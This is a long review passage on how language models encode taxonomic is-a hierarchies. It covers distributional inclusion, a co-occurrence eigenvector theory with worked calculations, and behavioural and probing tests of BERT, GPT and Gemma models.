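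Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, tested this on about 200 pairs of nouns. Human judges had marked whether one noun entailed the other, a relation that covers is-a links along with synonyms and some part-whole links. The researchers took each noun's typical contexts from Reuters news and searched the web for any that seemed to be missing. Of the 113 cases where one noun entailed another, 97 (86%) passed the inclusion test. Passing the test was weaker evidence of entailment, since only 97 of the 139 cases that passed (70%) were true entailments. Most of the entailments that failed the test involved words with several senses. "Capital" entails "town" in one sense, but the context "capital flow" comes from its financial sense and doesn't fit "town". The cases that passed without being entailments were harder to fix. For example, the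 typical contexts of "valley" all occur with "town" as well, though a valley is not a town.

Inclusion poorly predicts which word of a pair is broader, doing only about as well as word frequency. Geffet and Dagan note that an earlier inclusion measure picked the broader word 71% of the time, while choosing the more frequent word scored 70%. Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency?*, found the same on 106,397 pairs from the English WordNet, where two inclusion measures scored 72.2% and 73.0% and frequency alone scored 73.2%. The inclusion measures were almost always right when the broader word was clearly more common and mostly wrong when it was rarer.

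*Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) describes the idea that general words appear mostly in uninformative contexts. A rival measure based on this idea scored only 65.1% on the WordNet pairs, but it got some pairs right that frequency got wrong. Contexts therefore carry a little information about direction beyond what frequency provides.

*Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (2023) points out that the hypothesis also depends on how people phrase things. If a dog barks, then an animal barks, so "barks" is also a context for the broader word "animal". But "all dogs are furry" does not imply "all animals are furry", so a text full of "all" statements would break the pattern.

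### From word counts to vectors

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart (2026), asks less of the text. It doesn't compare the contexts of two words, and uses only how often the two words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs made up of words i and j, and let P_i be word i's overall share. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence is

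M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

The measure is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that appear together three times as often. It always stays between −2 and 2. For pairs that appear together about as often as chance predicts, it nearly equals pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), which linguists have used for decades.

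The next step goes from counts to vectors. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word one fixed vector. Earlier work had shown that, to a good approximation, it chooses vectors whose dot products reproduce M* as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word in such a way that multiplying by the matrix only rescales those numbers, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue supplies one coordinate of the word vectors:

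coordinate of word i on axis μ = (word i's number in eigenvector μ) × √λ_μ.

Axes with large eigenvalues are those along which the words differ most in position, and a model with few dimensions keeps only those.

The central assumption is that average co-occurrence depends only on distance in WordNet, the number of is-a links on the path between two concepts. Nava and Wyart checked it on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving nearer words more weight. They kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, matched each to one concept, and gave each concept a single parent so that the hierarchy formed a tree. The average fell roughly exponentially with distance d:

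f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d).

The table shows this kernel's values for a tree of seven words, in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The last column converts each value into how often the words appear together compared with chance.

| Distance | Example | f(d) | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 |
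| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The signal is small beyond the nearest neighbours. It is also an average, and the theory does not at first account for how individual pairs vary around it.

### Why broad branches come first

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for perfect binary trees, in which every concept above the bottom level has two children and all branches are equally deep. Co-occurrence depends only on distance, so swapping the two branches under any concept leaves the matrix unchanged, and the eigenvectors can therefore be sorted into two types. A level mode has the same value for all words at the same depth. A split mode has opposite values on the two branches below one branching point and is zero for every other word, because a word outside those branches is equally far from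 matching words in each, and their contributions cancel.

The second theorem orders the modes by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a level mode in which every word has a positive number. Among the leading split modes, those for taller subtrees have eigenvalues at least as large as those for shorter subtrees. This is because the matrix describing a small subtree's splits forms one corner of the matrix for a larger subtree, and the top eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of its corner. The main axes of the word vectors should therefore separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish, and finer distinctions, such as between daisies and poppies, should come later.

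These results hold for any kernel that is positive and falls with distance, not just the exponential formula. They extend to trees with more than two children per concept, as long as all concepts at the same depth have the same number of children. Most of WordNet is less regular than that, so real vectors can only approximate the structure the theorems describe.

### The organism tree in numbers

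The bird-fish split gives 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to the other five words. To find its eigenvalue, we multiply by the matrix and look at the entry for "bird":

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80.

The entry for "fish" is −1.80, and the others cancel to zero, so 1.80 is the eigenvalue. The flower-tree split has the same value.

The animal-plant split involves six words. Let "animal" have the number a, and "bird" and "fish" the number b. "Plant" then has −a, "flower" and "tree" have −b, and "organism" has 0. The matrix turns the entry for "animal" into

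[f(0) − f(2)] a + 2 [f(1) − f(3)] b = 1.801 a + 1.047 b,

and the entry for "bird" into

[f(1) − f(3)] a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2 f(4)] b = 0.524 a + 2.105 b.

For an eigenvector these must equal λa and λb, which gives

(λ − 1.801)(λ − 2.105) = 1.047 × 0.524 = 0.548.

The solutions are λ = 2.71 and λ = 1.20. The larger is the eigenvalue of the leading animal-plant split, where b is about 0.87 times a, so all three animal words fall on one side and all three plant words on the other. It is well above the 1.80 for bird against fish, as the theorem requires.

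The three level modes have eigenvalues of 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. All seven eigenvalues add up to 13.77, which matches the sum of the matrix's diagonal (7 × 1.967).

### Tests on word vectors and on Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia matrix and compared them with the theory. They also compared the theory with the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, after whitening them as Park and colleagues had. In both cases the organism tree showed the expected pattern, with one mode roughly constant at each level, followed by the animal-plant split and then finer splits.

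Because a single illustrative tree is weak evidence, they also sampled binary subtrees of depth 3, which have 15 words each, with up to 5,000 for each root word that had enough descendants. For each subtree, they took the top k eigenvectors from the theory and the top k from the real vectors, and measured how much the spaces spanned by the two sets overlap. The score is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for a random choice. Comparing whole spaces makes sense because eigenvectors for splits with equal eigenvalues, such as bird-fish and flower-tree, can mix freely.

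Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above a baseline made by shuffling the vectors among all the words. They also scored above a stricter baseline, made by keeping the same 15 vectors and shuffling only their positions in the tree, which rules out the possibility that any 15 words from one subject area would have done as well. The result also held with a different formula for the decay and with unwhitened Gemma vectors.

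The Gemma result is more informative than the word2vec result. The word2vec vectors come from the same matrix as the fitted kernel, so their agreement mainly shows that average distance is a good summary of the counts. Gemma learned from a much larger body of text by predicting the next token, and nobody fitted the kernel to its vectors. But only 21 root words had subtrees of the required depth, and subtrees from the same root share many words, so the thousands of samples per root amount to far fewer independent tests. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most scored above the stricter baseline.

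The match was much weaker inside the models. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the scores stayed above both baselines but fell well below those for the unembedding vectors. The prompts were single words such as "Animal", and the researchers did not search for the best layer, so different prompts or layers might raise the scores.

The fitted kernel also reproduces the near-right angles that Park and colleagues reported, which a later section examines.

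### What the theory leaves out

Nava and Wyart state the main limits of their theory. Their proofs apply to word2vec-style vectors and don't explain how training would lead a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to the same result. The theory also leaves out ambiguous words and how a model uses context to settle their meaning. "Cold" can mean an infection or a temperature, but the theory can't give it two positions.

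*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) fills part of the first gap. It studies a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts, and finds that next-token training tends to produce vectors built from the matrix's main components. In a small artificial dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the first component separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. Combining a few components gave nested groups, with felines inside mammals and mammals inside animals. The paper also shows that models learn the larger components first, so broad distinctions should appear before fine ones.

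The mathematical analysis treats each context's vector as a free variable, as if the network could produce any vector. This leaves out the attention and the layers that compute those vectors in a real transformer. The result on learning speed also assumes a squared-error loss, while language models normally train with cross-entropy. The analysis gives a reason to expect similar geometry from next-token training, but it doesn't explain what happens in Gemma's middle layers.

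The match with Gemma also doesn't show that word counts caused its geometry. A direct test would change the training text and check whether the vectors change as predicted. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tried something close to this with the months of the year, which form a circle in the vectors of many models. They removed all co-occurrences between different months from the Wikipedia counts and rebuilt the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

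Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", so a model can work out each month's position from words that aren't months. If hierarchies behave the same way, a model could place "pneumonia" under "lung disease" without reading a sentence that contains both. Nava and Wyart's paper reports no such removal test for a taxonomy, so this is still a prediction.

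### Where the direction of is-a could come from

Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, and it can be the same for different relations. "Bird" is two steps from its sibling "fish" and two steps from its ancestor "organism", so the theory predicts the same average similarity for both pairs. The split modes place "bird" on the animal side, but they don't show whether "bird" or "animal" is the broader category.

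That information can only come from the level modes. In the seven-word tree, the level mode with eigenvalue 1.73 places the words on a scale from general to specific, with −0.72 for "organism", −0.05 for "plant" and "animal", and 0.35 for the four words at the bottom. Someone who knew which end was general could combine this scale with the split modes to work out that "bird" belongs under "animal".

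This scale would be hard to find in real vectors because its eigenvalue of 1.73 is very close to the 1.80 of the bird-fish and flower-tree splits, and noise easily mixes modes with similar eigenvalues. The strongest level mode, at 3.47, is much easier to find but isn't a reliable scale of generality. It gives 0.48 to "organism", 0.47 to "plant" and "animal", and 0.28 to the bottom words. With the same kernel on a 15-word tree, the top word gets about 6% less than its own children. This mode measures how many close neighbours a word has, and the top word has no parent to count. Nava and Wyart's alignment scores cover all the modes together, so they don't show how well a level scale can be read from Gemma.

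The theory also leaves out word frequency, which M* divides out. Bott and colleagues found that frequency accounted for most of the success of the older inclusion measures. A language model has to learn how common words are to predict text, so it could still use frequency as a clue to which of two words is more general. The clue would often be wrong, however, because the more specific word can be the more common one, as "dog" is compared with "canine".

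Word order is another possible source. Geffet and Dagan mention methods that search for phrases like "companies, such as automakers", where the broader word comes first. Nava and Wyart count both orders together, which loses this information, but a model that predicts the next word keeps it.

Word statistics may also show which of two sentences entails the other. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the reverse. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether entailment can be detected from the probabilities that language models assign to pairs of sentences. An earlier theory predicted that people rarely write a sentence that the previous one already implies, so a low probability should be a sign of entailment.

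Across several general datasets, the probabilities distinguished entailment from other relations better than chance, but implied sentences tended to be more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicted. People repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumed. The original prediction worked better for sentences where entailment depends on "and" or "or". Text therefore contains some directional information that counts of word pairs miss. But these tests covered entailment in general, so they don't show that models use this information to arrange a taxonomy.

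### Does an origin in word counts mean that no hierarchy is represented?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". A sceptic could go further and argue that if word counts explain this organization, the model represents only word counts.

The philosophical case for this view starts from the fact that an internal state can correlate with many things. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". The same problem arises for a direction in a language model that responds to lung diseases. The direction may also respond to "inhaler",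 because that word often appears near "asthma". We then need some other reason to say that it represents lung diseases rather than words that turn up in writing about lungs.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes statistical encoding from a richer kind of representation. A statistical encoding compresses regularities in data, and the system's operations depend on where an item falls among those regularities. In the richer kind, they depend on what the item is about, and the system itself can register a mismatch as an error. A statistical encoding, however complex, doesn't become the richer kind unless the system uses it differently. On this distinction, the geometry in Gemma's vocabulary vectors is so far only evidence of statistical encoding.

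The opposing answer is that a representation's origin doesn't settle what it represents. *Representation in large language models* treats four conditions as sufficient for representation. Like Harding's first two criteria, they concern the information a state carries and how the system uses it. None of the four concerns origin. Landau and Keren themselves hold that content depends on both what caused a state and what later parts of the system do with it.

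The phrase "nothing more than word counts" is also misleading. The theory works only because co-occurrence follows distance in WordNet, so the counts already contain a good part of the hierarchy. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) argues more generally that, in an idealized setting, a system that learns which observations occur together ends up with similarities that reflect the statistics of the world behind those observations. Text reflects the world less directly, and people write about things together for many reasons besides their being the same kind of thing. But birds and fish have more in common than birds and flowers, which is presumably part of why people write about birds and fish together. A model could therefore learn the hierarchy from word counts.

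The second answer is logically stronger. Explaining how the geometry arose removes a reason to believe in a mechanism specifically for hierarchies, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses the geometry. Karkada and colleagues accept a similar origin for the circle of months and still cite studies in which models use circular geometry to do arithmetic.

The sceptic is right, though, that a match between theory and vectors can't establish that a model uses the structure. Nava and Wyart changed nothing inside a running model. Sakata and colleagues did, and their edits often changed which parent a model named, though the results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Nobody has yet shown that those edits act on the same axes word counts predict. Even if they do, a model that names the right parent may only be recalling that one link.

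## The view that models recall separate facts and do not reason from a hierarchy

On the separate-facts view, language models know many is-a links because people often write them down, but the models don't connect these links or draw conclusions from them.

This view holds that models store each link between concepts separately and that they do not reason by combining those links. The first claim could be true without the second, since a model might store links separately but still combine them when a question requires it. It would then behave much as if it had a hierarchy. Behavioural tests mostly bear on the claim about reasoning. If a model only recalls links, its knowledge should have gaps where the training text does, and rewording a question should often change the answer. The model should also fail on questions whose answers follow from the hierarchy but appear nowhere in that text.

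### Naming the broader category

In the simplest test, a model completes the sentence "A robin is a ___". The answer "bird" shows that the model associates robins with birds in this kind of sentence. That association might come from training text containing "a robin is a bird", or only from the two words often appearing together, so the answer is compatible with all three views.

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT on sentences such as "a daisy is a ___". BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The test used 18 nouns from nine categories, and the right category was always among BERT's five most likely words. It ranked first only 39% to 44% of the time, depending on model size, but every error repeated the noun, as in "a daisy is a daisy".

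Ettinger then added the word "not". For "A robin is not a ___", BERT still rated "bird" above "tree", and it preferred the false completion for every noun in the test. Its preferences followed strong associations, such as the one between robins and birds, regardless of what the sentence meant. BERT did much better on a few negative sentences of the kind people actually write, such as one about smokers finding that quitting isn't very easy. Ettinger attributes this to such statements being more frequent in the training text, and we would expect the same pattern from a model that relies on recall.

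BERT's accuracy also depended on whether the noun was singular or plural. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) expanded the test to 576 nouns and used each in a singular sentence ("A robin is a ___") and a plural one ("Robins are ___"). A model that represents robins as birds should complete both correctly, while a stored singular sentence would help with only one. Choosing among the nine categories, BERT was correct for 67.5% of the singular sentences and 44.1% of the plural ones. Its top completion of "Robins are" was "flowers".

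BERT got both the singular and plural versions right for 36.6% of the nouns. The figure would be about 30% if success on one version were independent of success on the other, and 44.1% if every noun BERT got right in the plural were also right in the singular. BERT's answers were therefore only partly consistent. A much simpler method, which picks the category whose word2vec vector is nearest to the noun's, got both versions right for 43.8%.

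Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, suspected that such simple prompts understated BERT's knowledge. They tried different wordings on 863 common nouns. "An apple is a ___" produced the expected category 30% of the time, and "An apple is a type of ___" only 16%. When asked what mauve is a type of, BERT answered wine, coffee and grape. "A ___, such as an apple" scored 48%. The best prompt named a second member of the category, as in "An apple is a ___. So is a pear," and scored 57% after the researchers removed answers that repeated the noun.

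Some of the remaining errors came from the scoring. For example, BERT correctly classified embezzlement as a felony, but the answer key listed a different category. A low score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the link between a noun and its category. But the spread from 16% to 57% supports the separate-facts view, because a model that looked up "apple" in a taxonomy should not depend so heavily on the wording. Hanna and Mareček also note that, in the earlier study, BERT did worse on uncommon nouns and on nouns that did not appear with their category in Wikipedia.

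By 2023 the scores were higher but still uneven. Shani and colleagues tested BERT, T5 (another Google model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 everyday things such as shoes, dogs and tables. The models recognized 30% to 83% of the links from these things to their broader categories, while people recognized 88%. For links from narrower kinds, such as sandal to shoe, the models recognized 43% to 60% and people 96%. These ranges combine results from two tasks, since the GPT models answered yes or no while BERT and T5 had 50 guesses at a missing word. The 88% for people suggests that some of the WordNet links in the answer key are doubtful.

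### Reversing links and joining them

Shani and colleagues tested direction by reversing the links each model had recognized. A model that accepted "a sandal is a type of shoe" should reject "a shoe is a type of sandal". A pass would show that the model treats the link as one-way, unless the model rejects too many statements in general. BERT and T5 could pass even more easily, because they only had to leave "sandal" out of their guesses, and a fairly rare word seldom appears among a model's guesses.

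All four models made more mistakes on the upper links than on the lower ones. They were more likely to accept that footwear is a type of shoe than that a shoe is a type of sandal. People use "shoe" and "footwear" almost interchangeably, so a model that relied on similarity would make this kind of mistake.

The transitivity test used chains in which the model had identified both links, such as sandal to shoe and shoe to footwear. The researchers then asked whether a sandal is a type of footwear. The GPT models did best, with GPT-3.5 slightly ahead of GPT-4, but no model was fully consistent. A pass shows only that the third answer agrees with the other two. The model's training text may have stated that sandals are footwear, or the model may answer yes whenever two things are closely related.

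The two tests are more informative together, because a model that relied only on relatedness would do well on transitivity, where the right answer is always yes, and badly on direction, where the right answer is always no. The GPT models did better than BERT and T5 on both tests. They also answered no to all 200 questions about random pairs, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent. This rules out a general tendency to answer yes, but random pairs are much easier to reject than reversed ones.

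Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, examined BERT's hidden states instead of its answers. They joined the vectors for two words, found the most similar pair in a set of labelled examples, and copied its label. This probe classified is-a pairs and unrelated pairs with 72.6% accuracy. In 666 chains where A is a B and B is a C, it correctly classified the link from A to C 66.2% of the time. This rose to 82.4% for chains in which it had classified both shorter links correctly.

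Lin and Ng conclude that BERT does not reliably respect transitivity. Shared vectors are a simpler explanation for the rise to 82.4% than the idea that BERT partly respects it. The pair (A, C) shares its first vector with (A, B) and its second with (B, C), so a method that compares these vectors will tend to succeed on all three pairs or fail on all three.

The labelled examples also included both long and short links. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* that a probe trained this way can learn transitivity from its training examples, and that a fair test would train it on direct links only. Lin and Ng's figure is therefore poor evidence for or against reasoning in BERT.

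### Inheritance with invented words

If a model has a usable hierarchy, it should apply the properties of a category to the category's members. Shani and colleagues tested this with real properties from a database of common knowledge. When GPT-4 accepted a property for a broad category such as footwear, it accepted the same property for a narrower kind such as sandals 73% of the time. The figure was 85% when it had also accepted the property for the category in between. BERT scored higher, at 80% and 92%, although it was the weaker model on most of the other tests. Real properties are a poor test because a model could have learned directly that sandals are manufactured, without inferring it from a broader category.

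Invented words remove this shortcut because the models can't have learned facts about them from training text. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether 22 models would infer that a "wug" can fly when told that it is a kind of robin. In the simple version, the researchers compared the probability of "can fly" after a sentence that made the wug a robin with its probability after one that made it a penguin. A higher probability after the robin sentence would suggest that the model had used the stated link to infer that a wug can fly.

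The models could still succeed by association, because "robin" in the first sentence makes "fly" more likely in the second, regardless of what a wug is. The researchers therefore added a "dax", which is a penguin, and compared the probability that the wug can fly with the probability that the dax can. Both animals now appear in the text, so the model has to track which invented word refers to which animal. The table gives the average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

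| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known animals | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | The same sentences, with the one about the dax in the middle | 47.2% |

The models' success with one invented word mostly disappeared once association could no longer produce it. Even when the models got the underlying fact wrong, they passed 41% of the simple wug items. For example, a model might correctly prefer the wug that is a robin as the one that can fly, but rate "a penguin can fly" above "a robin can fly". Such a model can't have passed by applying to the wug a property it knew robins had.

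Among models that read from left to right, as today's chatbots do, larger ones did worse. The accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fell to about 24% when the distractor came in between, even on items where it got the underlying fact right. It tended to assign the property to whichever invented word came last. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a smaller set of these items.

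The results from Misra and colleagues are the strongest behavioural evidence for the separate-facts view, because many of the models they tested had the necessary facts and the prompt supplied the missing link. However, they gave the models no instructions or worked examples, and they didn't test people on the same sentences.

Two years later, four newer models did considerably better on a similar task. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, invented the property instead of the animal, asking questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The models had two to nine billion parameters and additional training to follow instructions. The models couldn't recall whether corgis are daxable, so they had to use some connection between corgis and dogs.

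That connection might reflect similarity instead of category membership. To separate the two, the researchers included similar things from outside the category, such as bees for birds. The models should accept the property for members and reject it for everything else. They did so in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the similarity measure used to choose the non-members. On average, they leaned towards accepting the property for members even when the similarity was low.

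The models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were more alike, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured by human judgements. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because members of a category usually resemble it more than non-members do. Interventions on the models' hidden states also failed to separate the effect of similarity from that of category membership.

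People show a similar pattern. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study by the psychologist Sloman in which people were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Answers that vary with typicality therefore don't prove that a system lacks categories. But in medicine, a model that reasons this way would be least reliable for atypical cases, such as pneumonia without a cough.

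These results suggest that models can apply a single stored link, such as the one from corgi to dog, to new information, rather than only repeating stored statements. Each question involves only one link, so the test doesn't require anything more. The questions also all go from a broad category to a possible member, so they don't test whether a model would wrongly infer that all dogs are daxable because corgis are.

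### What newer models get right

Language models now have little trouble with direct questions about everyday categories. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" An answer counted as correct only if the model also rejected four wrong categories, such as vehicle and fruit. Most of the models, which had about 7 to 11 billion parameters, did well. However, a model could reject "vehicle" simply because cats and vehicles are unrelated, so the results show that the models have learned the links between categories, but not whether they use them to reason.

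Models still make errors on harder pairs. For *LLM-Hype*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2025) built true and false statements from several taxonomies. Some of the false statements paired siblings or reversed a true link, so a model can't reject them by noticing that the two things are unrelated. The researchers picked 40 cases that at least one model had got wrong and gave them to 12 models, each with two prompts. GPT-3.5 scored 60%, GPT-4 85%, Gemini 2.5 86.25% and GPT-4o 87.5%.

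Models have improved since GPT-3.5, but their scores need careful interpretation. Because the researchers chose difficult cases, the scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary links. Also, 29 of the 40 statements were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 72.5%. GPT-3.5 scored lower than that, and Qwen-2.5 scored only slightly higher, at 75%. GLM-4 made the fewest mistakes on true statements and the most on false ones, so part of its 83.75% may reflect a tendency to answer "true".

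Technical terms were harder for models than familiar ones. In the first round, models were nearly perfect on pairs such as person and astronaut but struggled with environmental terms such as "defoliation" and "seismic monitoring". Adding definitions to the prompt usually helped, but information about each term's place in the taxonomy did not help consistently and sometimes lowered the score. A model that could reason well from a hierarchy should have benefited from seeing part of it. Models showed a similar drop on specialist concepts in TaxoGlimpse, a benchmark covered in a later section.

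Newer models are much better at combining links that the prompt states. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models by giving them two statements about three entities and asking about a relation that followed from them. The task's 14 versions included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. In most versions, sufficiently large models reliably answered correctly, even with unfamiliar names. The prompt didn't state the answer and the models couldn't have read it in training, so they must have combined the statements in some way.

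None of the 14 versions used is-a links, but ordering by age is also directional and transitive. It would be surprising if a model could infer from two statements that Ann is older than Carl but not that a wug is an animal. The results also make it likely that larger models have overcome the collapse on COMPS, where the difficulty was keeping track of two invented words. That evidence is indirect, and rerunning COMPS on current models would settle whether they have.

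Longer chains would make a stricter test. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes such a test for orderings, in which researchers gave 22 open models an order of 11 items as ten neighbouring pairs and asked about items up to six steps apart. In one condition, the stated order was the reverse of the real one, so a model that relied on recalled facts would answer incorrectly. An is-a test could also reverse the real hierarchy, for example by telling the model that every lung disease is a kind of pneumonia in a fictional classification.

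The same study measured how much written reasoning the models needed at each distance. A model might write that viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and that pneumonia is a lung disease, then conclude that viral pneumonia is a lung disease. It would have reasoned from two links, which it could do even if it had stored them as unconnected facts. The separate-facts view could therefore be right about how models store facts but wrong about whether they reason from them.

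### Knowing a link without using it

Models that pass the direct questions can still fail to apply the same knowledge. Qin and colleagues gave models a written description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and asked whether it contained any mammals. The model had to use the fact that dogs are mammals without being asked about it directly. The strictest score required the model to answer correctly at every level of a chain, from dog through canine and mammal to animal, and to reject the wrong categories at each level.

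Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with versions trained further on images. The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, even though all the questions were in text. Most pairs scored about the same on direct questions about is-a links, so the image-trained versions had not learned more of them. The two versions' unembedding vectors also arranged concepts in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.95 or higher by Park and colleagues' method. Qin and colleagues conclude that the additional training helped the models use links they already had.

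This evidence partly supports the separate-facts view and partly counts against it. A text-only model can know that a dog is a mammal and still fail to recognize that a description of a dog involves a mammal, as we would expect if the link were an isolated fact. But if further training improves how a model uses the link without changing the link itself, then the way the model stores its facts does not prevent it from reasoning with them. The reason for the improvement is still unclear, because the analysis of the models' internal vectors was correlational and focused on a single pair of models.

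### Categories that nobody named

Most tests use a model already trained on many statements about dogs and mammals. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences about eight invented entities to the ordinary training text of several open models. They gave the entities and their properties made-up names, and arranged the entities in a tree with three levels of branching. Entities on the same branch shared properties, but none of these sentences named a category or said that one thing was a kind of another.

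One property appeared with only one entity. For that entity's closest sibling, the models assigned this property a higher probability than similar properties that belonged to entities on other branches. Learning the property should not have affected any other entity if the models stored each statement separately. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. They could also reconstruct the whole tree from the hidden states of OLMo 2 1B, a research model with one billion parameters.

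This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce more than a list of facts. But similarity could also explain the result. Two entities that share many properties will end up with similar vectors, so a new property may spread from one to the other even if the model doesn't represent their category. The test uses siblings without naming a parent, so it shows grouping by level but can't show the direction of an is-a link.

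Unexpectedly, with the same amount of text, larger models learned the individual statements faster but generalized less along the tree. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model can't store every statement quickly enough, so it benefits from grouping the entities, while a large one can memorize the statements. Additional ordinary training before the experiment strengthened generalization.

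If the same holds for real text, large models may handle rarely mentioned specialist facts much as the separate-facts view describes. However, eight entities are easy to memorize, and a model would be under more pressure to group the many thousands of concepts in a medical terminology. The largest model in the experiment had seven billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current systems have.

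### Recognizing a bird without having seen one labelled

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether links learned from text extend to pictures. They connected a language model to an image model trained without any text, using a small network that converts image features into vectors the language model can process. They trained only this network and kept both models fixed.

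During this training, the system learned to answer questions about narrow categories, such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, the training included no pictures labelled with any of the 53 broader categories. The researchers then showed the system new pictures and asked whether they contained a bird, an animal or a vegetable. It scored well above chance. When they replaced the language model with one that had random weights, the score was close to chance, so the knowledge behind the higher score came from text.

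The simplest explanation would be that the system recognizes a crow and then recalls that a crow is a bird. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained new versions with wrong labels. In one, they swapped labels within a category, so that pictures of penguins were labeled "crow". Scores for broader categories barely changed. In another, they shuffled labels across categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The scores fell to chance. A larger language model, with eight billion parameters, gave similar results.

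If the system had simply recalled the link from crow to bird, it should have answered that a kayak labelled "crow" was a bird, assuming it had learned the false labels for the narrow categories. A smaller experiment supports that assumption. The researchers swapped the labels of whole categories, so that all the bird names went with pictures of school supplies, and the system learned the narrow labels about as well as before. It scored 51.5 on the broader categories, which was not significantly different from its 57.5 without the swap. Chance was 34.7. The pictures that shared the bird names therefore had to look alike, but they didn't have to show birds.

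The result counts against the separate-facts view, at least for these models. Recalling one link at a time does not explain why the system fails with shuffled labels or why it succeeds when a whole category moves together. The result also counts against the idea that the models apply a general rule to whatever they identify as a crow, because such a rule would work for kayaks too. Success varied with how alike a category's pictures looked, but the language model's score on text questions about the same category did not predict it.

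A better explanation is that the language model's vectors for "crow", "parrot" and "cardinal" overlap with its vector for "bird". Training on similar-looking pictures then teaches the connecting network to map them to the shared part, while training on pictures of kayaks and hummus does not. This explanation is consistent with both the linear-structure view and the word-statistics view, since each implies that words from the same branch of a hierarchy have overlapping vectors.

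## Whether the geometry is specific to real hierarchies

Park and colleagues found that in Gemma's vocabulary vectors, a parent such as "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the step down to a child such as "mammal". This supports their view only if made-up categories don't produce the same angle, but Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found that they do. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they conclude that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That is true of some of the results, but later controls showed that others depend on what the words mean.

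### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on two new word lists, both written by ChatGPT. One sorted emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. The other contained five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated things. In a third test, they kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, like those of a model before training. The plots showed the same right angles in all three cases.

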